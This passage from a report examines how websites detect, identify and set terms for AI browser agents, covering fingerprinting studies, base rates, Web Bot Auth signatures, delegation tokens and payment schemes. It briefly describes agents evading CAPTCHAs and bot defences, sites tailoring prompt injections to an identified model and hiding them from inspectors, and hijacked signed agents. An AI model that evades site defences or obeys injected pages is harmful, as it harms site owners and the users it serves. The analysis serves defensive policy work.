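| Everything the study recorded | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

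Across the studies, the evidence a site gets first is the weakest, and combining several kinds of evidence works best. Fayolle and colleagues also found cloud agents easier to recognise than local ones. They could identify every cloud agent from the address and connection alone, but they confused the local agents with each other.

Many of the mistakes confused one agent with another, rather than an agent with a person. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT sent almost the same greetings and headers, and a classifier that used only one of these never identified Gemini correctly. Such errors are tolerable for a shop that wants to exclude agents from its visitor statistics, but not for an owner who wants to complain to the right company.

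In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a site that already knows its visitor is an agent can identify the AI model driving it. They gave 14 models 1,050 tasks each on Wikipedia and Amazon, and recorded only the agents' actions and their timing. The average F1 score was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The "up to 96%" in the paper's abstract is for one distinctive model on one set of tasks. Identifying the model wouldn't tell a site owner whom to hold responsible, because many operators can build agents on the same model.

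### Unfamiliar agents and real traffic

The near-perfect scores come from tests on the same tasks and agents that the classifiers had learned from. When Wang and colleagues trained theirs on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser properties raised it to at least 0.93. A shop that used both kinds of evidence could therefore probably still tell agents from people on a new page layout.

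New agents are a bigger problem. The "FP-Agent" classifier can only choose among people and the seven agents it was trained on, so it would have to label Muse as one of those. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether their classifier could detect that a model was unfamiliar. It usually did better than chance, but often not by much. When they kept the same models but changed the harness, the software that connects a model to the browser, identification fell to roughly chance. Training on one website and testing on the other also gave poor results, with F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.30.

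These failures were in telling models apart, which is harder than telling agents from people. None of the seven agents in "FP-Agent" moved the pointer continuously as a person does, and an unfamiliar agent may well not do so either. But nobody has shown how long such differences will last. The ChatGPT agent's browser properties changed while Wang and colleagues were measuring them, and Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change within four months. Even so, none of the four studies trained a classifier on one version of an agent and tested it on the next.

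The evidence on human visitors is limited. Kang and colleagues had people use a researcher's laptop to avoid logging the participants' network addresses, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that laptop's connection and headers rather than those of people in general. Fayolle and colleagues made the human visits themselves, from two Linux computers. They ran the local agents on the same computers, so a difference in hardware can't explain how their classifier told those agents from people. Wang and colleagues had the most varied group, but all were undergraduates at one university.

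None of the studies tested Muse or Dots, and a persistent agent's most common task may give a detector little evidence. An agent that checks a television's price opens the page, reads it and leaves. It may not type or click at all, in which case the site loses its best evidence and has to rely on the address, connection and browser. The site can examine these on each of the 504 visits, but if the agent looks like an ordinary customer every time, the repeat visits add little evidence beyond their suspicious regularity.

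Detection is also much less effective in everyday use than in the experiments. When Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The exception, Manus, is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 sites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten in. DataDome has a commercial interest in this result because it sells bot protection, but the result is consistent with the Cloudflare test.

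### Why a small error rate stops many people

Even an accurate detector can flag more people than agents if agents are rare. In a hypothetical example, a shop gets a million visits a day, 1% of them from agents. Its detector catches 95% of agent visits (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of human visits (its false-positive rate). Each day it would flag 9,500 agent visits and 9,900 human visits.

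The detector catches 9,500 of the 10,000 agent visits and misses 500. It also flags 1% of the 990,000 visits by people, which is 9,900. If the shop blocks everyone the detector flags, slightly more than half of the visits it stops are by people. The balance depends heavily on how common agents are:

| Agents' share of visits | Agent visits stopped | People's visits stopped | People's share of all stopped visits |
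|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% |

The actual share of traffic from agents varies a lot between sites. DataDome reported that AI agents made up 9.75% of one customer's traffic over 30 days, but its counts of AI agents generally include crawlers. The share from agents that drive a browser is probably much lower, which would put most shops nearer the top of the table.

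If agents made up 1% of visits, the shop would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 for people to account for only 1% of the visits it stops. The experiments are far too small to establish that. Kang and colleagues' classifier recognised all 30 people as human from their behaviour, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of people would also get all 30 right about three times in four. To be reasonably confident of a rate as low as 1 in 10,000, researchers would have to test around 30,000 people without an error.

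How much these errors matter depends on what the shop does with a flag. If it only removes flagged visits from its statistics, 9,900 mistakes in a million hardly change anything. If it turned those people away at the checkout, it would lose sales. A shop can choose a stricter threshold and let more agents through, or slow flagged visitors down instead of blocking them. Waiting until it has flagged the same visitor several times helps less than it seems to, because someone whose unusual browser sets off the detector today will probably set it off again tomorrow.

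### Impostors and allow-lists

Site owners who don't trust fingerprinting may prefer an allow-list, which admits visitors that give the name of a known AI service. But attackers falsify these names. DataDome's *AI Traffic Report* counted 16.4 million requests in early 2026 that falsely used the name of Meta's crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, and 7.9 million that falsely used the name ChatGPT-User. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4% of the requests made under its name.

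The two large counts together come to well under 1% of the 7.9 billion requests from AI agents that DataDome recorded in January and February. The name is therefore good enough for a site owner who wants to know roughly how much traffic ChatGPT sends.

The name a visitor gives isn't enough to decide whether to let it past security checks, because an attacker can choose whichever name the site trusts. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* reports more than six million requests that posed as AI crawlers while looking for passwords and other private files. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an online marketplace where 414,210 visits used an AI agent's identity as cover for credential stuffing, the practice of trying stolen passwords on many accounts. A real agent, meanwhile, posed as a desktop browser. An allow-list based on names would have admitted the attackers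 and failed to identify the agent.

Banks and shops still have a reason to keep such lists. The identification company Fingerprint surveyed 300 leaders at US financial firms, and 40% said their main fear was losing customers by blocking genuine AI assistants (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*). While 95% were confident that they could tell real assistants from impostors, only 45% said they had detected and stopped them in real time. The gap is large, although self-reported confidence is weak evidence and Fingerprint sells a remedy for this problem.

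An allow-list is safer if the site also checks the agent's name against something an impostor can't easily copy, such as a cryptographic signature or the IP addresses that Google publishes for Google-Agent. But the agent's operator has to make that check possible.

### What detection costs visitors

A site that detects agents by their behaviour has to record every visitor, because it doesn't know in advance which ones are agents. In the shop example, people make 99 of every 100 recorded visits, and most of them may never have used an agent. The shop logs their typing and pointer movements because other people use agents, and it is unlikely to have clearly asked their permission.

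Those records can also identify people. Kang and colleagues cite a two-year study of 150,000 people's browsing behaviour, in which Crichton and colleagues found that a person lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new session. One shop would probably learn less, because it sees only part of anyone's browsing, but a detection company whose scripts run on thousands of sites could see much more. People also can't delete their typing rhythm as they can a cookie. A site could reduce the risk by keeping only the detector's result and discarding the recordings, though visitors would have to trust that it had done so.

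Disabled people are likely to be wrongly blocked more often than other users. Someone who navigates by keyboard or with a screen reader may leave no pointer path, and dictation software can enter a whole phrase at once, much as some agents do. A detector trained on students using a mouse could easily misclassify them as software, and would tend to do so on every visit. A CAPTCHA may not help much, since Fayolle and colleagues cite earlier research that raised accessibility concerns about the newer kinds. Correctly detecting an agent can also do harm if the person relies on it because she can't use the site by hand.

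Better recognition of agents can also put their users at risk. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that if the operator of a malicious site knows which model is behind an agent, the operator can choose a prompt injection that works on that model. The operator can also show the harmful page only to that model, so that an inspector using a different one finds nothing wrong.

Operators can sometimes evade detection by making their agents harder to recognise. Fayolle and colleagues tested seven common defences, including CAPTCHAs, a proof-of-work challenge and Cloudflare's free tools, and two combinations of them. OpenClaw got past all of them, as did Claude for Chrome with one of the two models tested. Products that advertised a stealth mode often did worse, because their disguises introduced inconsistencies that made them stand out. The agents that got through could still be recognised from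 their fingerprints, so the defences were evidently not using all the available information.

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a simple change to the agents' behaviour cut their classifier's score from 0.92 to 0.44 in one test. Retraining it on the changed behaviour raised the score to 0.96. The retraining takes seconds but needs new examples, and collecting the original set took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for the commercial models. A detection company can spread such costs over hundreds of customers, but a museum would have to buy the service or go without detection.

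Retraining a detector works only while agents still behave differently from people. Operators have ordinary commercial reasons to make agents better at using pages designed for people, and some of those improvements may also make agents type and scroll more like people. As agents and people become harder to tell apart, a detector will miss more agents or mistakenly stop more people.

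## Web Bot Auth: signed requests that name the operator

Site owners could identify agents without guessing if operators marked their requests in a way that impostors couldn't copy. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a method called Web Bot Auth, in which the operator adds a cryptographic signature to each request. The current draft, from September, is Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

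To sign requests, an operator creates two mathematically related keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Only someone with the private key can compute a valid signature for a message, but anyone can use the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the signed text.

### One signed request

Suppose the operator of a cloud-browser agent owns the domain agent.example. It publishes its public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed address on that domain. When the agent checks the price of a television, its request might look like this, with the long values shortened:

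```
GET /televisions/55-inch HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796083200; expires=1796083500;
    keyid="NFcW..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:kZ3v...:
```

The Signature-Agent field gives the domain where the shop can find the directory. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, which here is the shop's domain name, the type of request (GET), the page's path and the Signature-Agent field. It also gives the signature's creation and expiry times, which are five minutes apart, in seconds since the start of 1970. The keyid is a short code computed from the public key, so the shop can pick the right key if the directory has several. The Signature field contains the signature.

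The shop's server first checks whether it already has that key from agent.example. If it doesn't, it fetches the directory and keeps a copy for later visits. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request and tests the signature with the public key. If the signature is valid and hasn't expired, the shop can attribute the request to agent.example and decide whether to admit, slow down or refuse it. If the shop can't reach the directory, Meunier and Major advise against treating the signature as either valid or false, because the operator's server may be down.

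An impostor can write "https://agent.example" in its request, just as it can falsify a user-agent string, but it can't produce a signature that matches the keys published at that address. The shop has to remember which address each key came from. Otherwise an impostor could get the shop to collect a key from the impostor's own domain, then sign with that key while naming agent.example.

Someone who obtains a copy of a signed request can reuse the signature until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, and they let operators sign as little as the site's domain name and the Signature-Agent field. A signature that covers only those two works for every page on the site. The signature in the example works only for the same television page, and only for five minutes. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison recorded a request from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent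 with a signature that covered the path and lasted an hour. The request's user-agent string named Chrome, which shows that an agent can keep the browser string that makes pages display properly and still identify itself with its signature.

A signature identifies a domain, not a company. Most people in the industry know who owns chatgpt.com, but anyone can register a domain, sign requests correctly for a day and then abandon it. When signed requests keep arriving from an unknown domain, the shop learns only that the sender has access to the domain's keys. The shop can still use that to limit the visitor's requests, but it is less useful for taking legal action.

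### The Signature Agent Card

Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that operators also publish a Signature Agent Card, a file that describes the agent. A shopping agent's card might include these entries:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://agent.example/card",
  "client_name": "Example Agent",
  "contacts": ["mailto:bots@agent.example"],
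  "web_bot_auth": {
    "rfc9309-product-token": "ExampleAgent",
    "rfc9309-compliance": false,
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "purpose": "shopping",
    "rate-expectation": "avg=10rps;max=100rps"
  }
}
```

The product token is the agent's name for use in robots.txt, and site owners have no such name for Muse. The next line shows that this operator doesn't promise to follow the file. A contact address would have helped Read the Docs, whose email about a Facebook tool bounced, if someone at the company had answered. The "trigger" entry has only two possible values, "fetcher" for requests that a user initiates and "crawler" for autonomous scanning. The operator of a persistent agent that checks a page every ten minutes all night would presumably label it a fetcher, so the card would repeat the ambiguity that operators already use to exempt their agents from robots.txt.

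Every entry is the operator's own claim, and Guerreiro and colleagues forbid sites from treating any entry as verified behaviour. The expected request rate is still free text. Their examples include "500 rps" (requests per second) and "Spikes during reindexing". A site can't tell even from "avg=10rps" whether the operator will send ten requests a second to that site or to the whole web, or over what period the operator calculates the average.

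The stated rate could serve as a limit only if the operator defined it per site and over a fixed period. The site could then enforce it without the operator's help by counting the requests signed for agent.example and refusing any above the limit. Signatures make this much easier because the count doesn't depend on internet addresses. A fetcher such as xAI's can defeat a per-address limit by spreading its requests over thousands of addresses, but requests signed for agent.example would all count towards the same total.

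In the earlier example, 100,000 agents each check one page every five minutes. A limit of ten requests a second would admit only 3% of their requests, so each agent would reach the page about nine times a day instead of 288. The operator would then have a good reason to fetch the page once and share the copy, which would give its users fresher prices than nine checks a day.

A rate limit on the site's own server doesn't penalise an operator for exceeding the rate it stated. A shop could create a penalty by making the stated rate a condition of access in a written agreement. A network such as Cloudflare could stop vouching for operators that exceed their stated rates, much as it removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive business practices, though a misleading file written for servers to read would be an unusual case.

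The site would also need evidence of how many requests the operator had sent. Ordinary logs are easy to dispute because the site writes them. Signatures can work as receipts because the site can't forge them. But if an operator reuses one signature for a day, a thousand log entries prove only that it signed once. A nonce, a random value that the operator uses only once, makes every signature different, so a thousand valid signatures are good evidence of a thousand requests. The March version of Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026) recommended that agents include a nonce. The September draft does not, though a site may still ask for one. The site would also have to keep a copy of the key directory, because operators replace their keys.

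Receipts like these could help the museum whose ticket site failed under the combined load of several operators' agents. If all the operators had signed their requests, the museum would know which domains sent them and what share came from each. X, by contrast, sued Bright Data without a figure for the company's share of the scraping.

### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI appears to be the most consistent signer among the large operators. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that the agent signs every request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says that the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work also signs its requests, and that site owners can use the signature and a published key to confirm that a request comes from ChatGPT. Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, under the name agent.bot.goog, and its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* still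 calls the system experimental.

Muse signs only a small share of its requests, as Rijo reported, so an unsigned visit may still come from Muse. It is unclear whether Dots sign their requests. OpenAI may well use the same signing system for all its cloud browsers, but its documentation of the ChatGPT Work browser doesn't establish that. Site owners could test whether a dot signs by asking it to open one of their pages and checking the server's log for a Signature-Agent field.

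Sites can check signatures themselves or have the network in front of their servers do it. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent as verified and gives the address of its key directory. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, Amazon's web firewall service and the hosting company Vercel also check signatures. The ticket marketplace SeatGeek built its own check for ChatGPT agent. Its engineers warn that small mistakes, such as including a web address's query parameters in the path, make genuine signatures fail. They compared their results with those of Cloudflare's software to find such errors. A company with engineers can manage this, but a campsite owner would almost certainly rely on a network or a plug-in.

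Amazon is also involved in the proposed standard, since Kirazci, who co-wrote the card, works there. Signed requests would be an obvious way for an agent to satisfy Amazon's rule that outside bots identify themselves, although OpenAI's ChatGPT-User identified itself and still wasn't allowed into the store.

The standard is behind schedule. The IETF chartered the working group on October 23, 2025, and the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* lists two 2026 deadlines for sending documents to the steering group that approves standards. The group was to submit the signing method and a way to convey information about bots by April 30. It missed that deadline. It adopted Meunier and Major's draft as its own document only on September 1 and had not yet submitted it. The card was still an individual proposal in late October. Operational guidance was due by August 31, but the IETF page listed no document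 for it at the start of September.

Companies adopted the standard before it was finished, so they have to handle changes to it. OpenAI's request of August 2025 used an older form of the Signature-Agent field. Some software still sends that form, and the September draft lets sites accept it. The card and the signing method are also not fully compatible. Meunier and Major allow a signed request to point to a card, but Guerreiro and colleagues wrote eight weeks later that the signing draft prohibits the label needed for this.

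### Which user authorised the visit

A signature from chatgpt.com shows that a request came through OpenAI's systems, but not which user wanted it, or whether any user did. The IETF excluded user authentication from the working group's scope. Meunier and Major give an example in which a user's agent works through another company's cloud browser and both sign the request. Even then, the site learns only that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

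*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a way to prove that a user has authorised an agent. It builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the systems behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". The agent would carry three signed digital statements, called tokens. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token records that the user has authorised the agent within certain limits. A site could check all three before letting the agent do anything.

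For the television errand, the delegation token might allow the agent to buy one television for up to $500 before the end of the month. The shop could then refuse if the agent tried to add a three-year service plan or open the customer's order history. The customer wouldn't have to give the operator her password, and she could withdraw the permission without changing her password. This would address much of Amazon's complaint about Muse storing credentials. But it would work only if the shop accepted such tokens, so it wouldn't give the agent access to a shop that doesn't want agents.

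How much privacy people would lose depends on the site. Amazon already knows who its logged-in customers are, so a delegation token would tell it little more. But anyone can look at a campsite's public booking page without giving a name. If the campsite demanded proof of authorisation from agents, people using agents would have to identify themselves to read a page that others read anonymously. The company that issued the identity token might also learn which sites they used. It seems sensible for sites to ask for proof of delegation only where a person would have to log in.

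An agent identifier can reveal less about the user. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers that indicate whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about that instance available to those who deal with it, partly because people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. With such an ID, the shop could report that agent 8471 had checked the same page 5,000 times that morning. The operator could stop that agent without stopping other users' agents, and the shop wouldn't need the user's name.

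If an agent used the same ID on every site, sites could track its user as they do with cookies, except that she couldn't delete the ID. A landlord's website and an online pharmacy could compare records and find that the same agent had visited both. The operator could prevent this by giving each agent a different ID for each site and keeping a list of which IDs belong to which agent. A court or the police could still demand that list, but operators of cloud agents already hold detailed records of what their users' agents do.

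A signature that names only the operator can still identify a person who runs her own agent. Someone who runs an open-source agent under her own domain would sign every visit with a key that only she uses, while Muse's users would share Meta's keys with millions of others. In March, Meunier and Major prohibited keys tied to a particular person. In September they kept the warning about tracking but dropped the prohibition. That makes it easier for individuals to take part, but they give up their anonymity if they do.

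### A signed agent can still misbehave

None of these schemes proves that an agent behaves well. If a malicious web page takes control of a signed agent through prompt injection, the agent's harmful requests will still carry valid signatures. A delegation token could limit the damage, for example by preventing a purchase, but it wouldn't stop an agent from reading a permitted page too often. Signatures would have exposed the attackers who posed as a known AI agent while trying stolen passwords, but not a criminal who opened an account with a real operator and used its agent to do the same.

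Sites can at least build a record of each signer's conduct. The working group isn't developing a way to share such records, because its charter excludes assigning reputations to bots. Each site must judge an operator on its own experience or rely on a company that monitors traffic across many sites.

### Why an operator might not sign

Signing is voluntary, and a site can't make it compulsory just by demanding signatures. The draft lets a server refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signed one. But people's browsers don't sign, so a site that demanded signatures from everyone would turn away its human visitors. To demand them only from agents, the site would first have to recognise the agents, probably by fingerprinting. Meunier and Major also warn that a missing signature isn't evidence that a visitor is an agent or is hiding something. Signatures are therefore much more useful for admitting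 trusted agents than for finding the others.

An operator may also lose access by signing. Suppose 19 of every 100 shops refuse signed agents, and only five can recognise and block anonymous ones. The first figure is about the share of merchants' sites that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues' openly identified programs couldn't read. An operator that signs could then offer its users 81 shops, while a rival that doesn't sign could offer 95. Users would probably choose the rival, and few would know why it works better. Signing wouldn't make commercial sense until many more shops accepted signed agents or got better at catching anonymous ones.

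Sites can give operators a reason to sign by treating signed agents better. A shop might exempt them from CAPTCHAs, allow them more requests or give them access to an interface built for software. But an operator could then sign its requests to shops that reward signing and stay anonymous at those that refuse agents, whose owners most want to know about its visits. To prevent this, a law or agreement would have to require the operator to sign all its requests.

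Operators can fairly object to a rule that makes signing compulsory, because it would help shops that want to prevent price comparison as much as those that want to protect their customers. The rule would be easier to defend if it came with limits on why a dominant shop may refuse a well-behaved agent.

### Stolen keys

If someone steals an operator's private key, they can sign requests in its name. The draft has no way to revoke a key immediately, so the operator has to delete the public key from its directory and wait for sites to replace their saved copies. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, sites may keep the directory for a day. A site that fetched it a minute before the deletion could accept the thief's requests for almost 24 hours. Meunier and Major suggest short signature lifetimes as a faster remedy, but this mainly helps against stolen signatures, because a thief with the key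 can make new ones.

Soon after the working group began, Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, raised the related concern, shared by his colleague Jonathan Hoyland, that message signatures might not be secure enough for identifying bots. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection on which it was sent, so that it would be useless on any other. The September draft doesn't do this, partly so that signatures still work when a network such as Cloudflare passes the request on to the site.

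The operator of a cloud browser can keep its private key on its own servers, where it is easier to protect than on a user's laptop. If Perplexity put one shared key in every copy of Comet, somebody would eventually extract it and could pose as Comet anywhere. Perplexity could instead give each device its own key, but that would help sites track the device's owner. It could also have its servers sign each request before the browser sends it. Server signing would protect the key better, but Perplexity might worry that it would weaken the company's legal argument that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's site.

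### Gatekeepers and small bots

Because any site can fetch an operator's keys directly, a new bot doesn't need anyone's permission to sign. Its developer needs only a domain, a key pair and somewhere to publish the directory. An early version of the working group's charter, *DRAFT Charter*, said the system should not create new "choke points" around bot identity. The approved charter is looser. It asks the group to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to address the effects on the openness of the web.

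The bottleneck is more likely to come from how sites use the protocol than from the protocol itself. Most small site owners won't check the reputation of agent.example, and will accept whatever list of trusted bots their network provides. A student's new accessibility tool could sign every request correctly and still be blocked because nobody at Cloudflare has heard of it. Cloudflare's engineers helped write both drafts, and the company sells the service that admits or blocks bots. Guerreiro and colleagues would let anyone publish a list of bots, so site owners could in principle choose among several. But Meunier and Major noted in their March draft that a public list raises the question of who controls it. A choice of lists also does little good if most site owners never change the default.

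Small bots might have a better chance if they could prove something relevant without building a reputation under one name. IETF (2026) scheduled 40 minutes of the working group's July meeting for a proposal on anonymous bot authentication, as much time as for the signing method. In principle, an agent could then show that it had permission to make ten requests a minute without revealing whose agent it was. The campsite could control its load and the user would keep her privacy. But if the agent broke the booking page, the campsite would again have nobody to contact, unless the company that issued the permission could trace the agent.

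## Permission files, payment and Meta's crawling terms

A site owner who can identify an agent's operator still needs a way to set conditions for the agent's visits. Robots.txt only lets owners allow or block access to pages. An owner may want to let agents check availability but not book anything without a person's approval, or to charge them for access. Several recent proposals would let owners publish such conditions in a file or charge for each request. In October 2026 Meta instead sought consent through its own contract terms, under which businesses on its platforms would let it crawl their websites.

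### Rules for what an agent may do

Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called agent-permissions.json, which an owner places at a fixed address on the site. Its rules cover parts of a page, such as a button or a form. The campsite whose booking page an agent checked all night could publish these two:

```
"resource_rules": [
  { "verb": "read_content",
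    "selector": "#availability",
    "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "rate_limit":
      { "max_requests": 1, "window_seconds": 3600 } } },
  { "verb": "submit_form",
    "selector": "#booking",
    "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
]
```

The first rule lets an agent read the availability table once an hour, which would cut the 48 overnight checks to eight. The second lets it submit the booking form only if a person confirms. The software that controls the agent's browser can check such rules before each action and block any action they forbid, so compliance doesn't depend on the language model's judgement.

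Owners can also write guidelines in plain English, for example that an agent must add "bot" to the username of any account it opens. The model has to interpret these guidelines, which makes them less reliable and gives a malicious site another place to hide a prompt injection. The file can also direct agents to an API. Muse used the API every time Loosemore let it choose, so these directions might work well.

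The rate limit is hard to apply across many agents because Marro and colleagues' software applies the rules in each agent's browser, where an agent can easily count only its own actions. If 100,000 agents each checked the campsite once an hour, all of them would obey the rule, but the server would still get about 28 requests a second. To prevent this, the operator would have to count its agents' visits together. Each agent also has to consult the rule before it loads the page, because afterwards the server has already handled the request.

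Marro and colleagues have written a library for agent developers and a tool that generates the permission file from a site owner's instructions, but they name no site or operator that has adopted the format. If an agent ignores the file, nothing happens unless the site has some other way to stop it. Marro and colleagues left enforcement out deliberately, partly because small sites couldn't afford it. They expect developers to comply because agents that follow the file should meet fewer blocks and CAPTCHAs.

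They base this hope on search engines' long record of following robots.txt. Search engines had a lot to lose if sites shut them out, whereas an agent that looks like Chrome can often ignore a rule without being caught. A robots.txt file might still help in court, because a log showing that an operator's software fetched it every day would be evidence that the operator knew the rules.

### Rules for what happens to the content

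An agent can obey every rule about clicking and still pass what it reads to a team that trains AI models. In January 2025, the IETF set up the AIPREF working group to standardize how website owners state how AI companies may use their content. In the group's drafts, an owner who objects to training can add "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to robots.txt or to a page's HTTP headers. The group missed its original target of finishing by August 2025.

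Cloudflare introduced a similar system in September 2025 and applied it to the robots.txt files it manages for more than 3.8 million domains. The system has separate settings for search, training and using a page to answer someone's question. Cloudflare set search to "yes" and training to "no", but left the third setting blank because it didn't know what its customers wanted. The files therefore contain no preference about answering questions, which is how fetchers and persistent agents mostly use pages.

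Neither system prevents an AI company from using the content anyway. A preference against training can have legal force in the EU, where copyright law lets companies mine published works for data unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. For online content, the reservation must be machine-readable. A preference against training doesn't reduce server load, because the operator has already fetched the page by the time the preference applies.

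Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025, lets website owners charge AI companies for using their content. A line in robots.txt points to a licence file, where the owner can allow free use, ask for credit or demand payment, either for each crawl or for each AI answer that draws on the content. Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and Ziff Davis were among the first supporters, but no major AI company had agreed to pay at launch. A related organisation, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate for its members, much as music rights societies do for songwriters. This could help small publishers, which have little chance of negotiating with OpenAI on their own.

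If a crawler ignores the licence, the owner can sue for copyright infringement or use a network such as Fastly to block unlicensed crawlers. A copyright licence gives the owner little control over the television errand, because the agent needs only the price, and copyright does not protect facts.

### Paying for a request

When the web was new, its designers reserved a response code for payment, 402 ("Payment Required"). Marro and colleagues explain that it never caught on because sites came to rely on advertising and subscriptions instead. Cloudflare revived it in July 2025 for Pay per Crawl, which it first offered as a private test. It works like this:

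1. A crawler asks for a page and signs its request, so that Cloudflare knows whom to bill.
2. Cloudflare, which sits in front of the site, sends a 402 response with the price, for example "crawler-price: USD 0.005".
3. The crawler repeats its request and adds a header that accepts the price. It can save a step by stating the most it will pay in its first request.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page with a header that confirms the charge.
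5. Cloudflare adds up the charges, collects the money from the operator and pays the site owner.

The owner sets one price for the whole site and can let particular crawlers in free or block them. Unlike permission files, the system can enforce the owner's terms by refusing pages to crawlers that don't pay, at least when Cloudflare recognises them, but an agent that passes for a human visitor gets the page without paying.

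Cloudflare designed the system for crawlers, but it could bill a persistent agent the same way if the operator signed the agent's requests. Most of Muse's requests carry no signature, so Cloudflare would first have to recognise them and couldn't safely bill Meta for them. Marro and colleagues also list x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. It uses the same response code but lets an agent pay a site directly in digital currency.

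### What a price would change

The effect of a price depends on what the owner wants it to cover. In the earlier example of 100,000 agents that each checked one page every five minutes, bandwidth cost about $200 a day for 28.8 million requests, or $0.000007 each. A site that earns $5 from advertising for every thousand page views would have to charge half a cent per request to replace that income, about 700 times the bandwidth cost.

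| | Price covers bandwidth ($0.000007) | Price replaces advertising ($0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| Television errand, 504 requests | Less than half a cent | $2.52 |
| 100,000 agents checking separately for a day | About $200 | $144,000 |
| One shared copy every five minutes for a day | A fifth of a cent | $1.44 |
| Researcher collecting a million pages | $7 | $5,000 |

At half a cent, an operator would almost certainly fetch the page once and share the copy. It would probably do the same at the lower price, because $200 a day is about $73,000 a year for a single page and a shared copy is cheap to set up. If each customer sees a different page, agents can't share a copy, but the operator could save money by checking less often. At the higher price, one agent would cost $1.44 a day if it checked every five minutes and 12 cents if it checked every hour, a difference that matters to a company charging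 $20 a month for a subscription.

When operators share copies, a site owner who wants less traffic should be pleased. But an owner who hoped to earn $144,000 a day would get $1.44, and might forbid sharing, which would bring the load back. Payment per request also gives sites a reason to make agents send more requests, for instance by spreading a timetable over ten pages. A shop that did this would lose customers to its competitors, a risk that a public register doesn't face.

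Small operators would be at a disadvantage. A shared copy costs the same $1.44 a day whether ten people use it or 100,000, so a large operator pays far less per user. Large operators can also negotiate, as Meta did with Walmart and Best Buy, while a student who built an accessibility tool would pay the listed price and need a billing account. Researchers could easily afford to cover a site's bandwidth but often couldn't afford to replace its advertising income. Sites could exempt them, but someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher, and people testing sites for discrimination can't identify themselves to those sites.

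Operators would probably pass the cost on to users. Someone on a free plan might get one check a day, while a subscriber's agent could check every few minutes and book the cancelled campsite pitch first. People could still open the page themselves for free, so the charges would most affect those who use an agent because a disability makes the site hard to use.

A free allowance would reduce most of these effects. If a site charged an operator only after its first 1,000 requests each day, the student and many researchers would pay nothing, and an operator with 100,000 agents would still have a reason to share. The site would need to watch for operators that split their traffic among several domains to collect the allowance more than once.

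### Cloudflare's default and the open web

Most site owners will never write a permission file or set a price, so their network provider's default matters a great deal. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who found that content creators strongly wanted control over AI crawlers but seldom used the more effective network-level blockers. For domains new to its network, Cloudflare's default is now to block bots it classifies as agents on pages with advertisements.

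This default reverses the usual practice of letting agents in when a site's owner has stated no preference. Cloudflare's guess that owners want this is reasonable, since a site usually loses an advertising view when an agent reads a page for someone. But the owner of a new blog with one small advertisement may care more about having readers, and may not know that the block exists.

The default also mainly affects agents that are easy to recognise, since most of the agents Wang and colleagues tested got past Cloudflare's free controls. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the default too, because operators have more reason to pay for access if they would otherwise be blocked.

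EFF argued in June 2026 that new standards for controlling automated access threaten the open web. Default blocks, signatures and payment together make that a serious worry. Anyone can now write a program that reads public pages, and new search engines, archives and price-comparison tools have depended on this. Signatures could already let a few network companies decide which newcomers get in. If sites also required a billing account, the large AI operators they complain about would find it easiest to comply. Permission files carry much less of this risk than payment, because any program can read them without an account.

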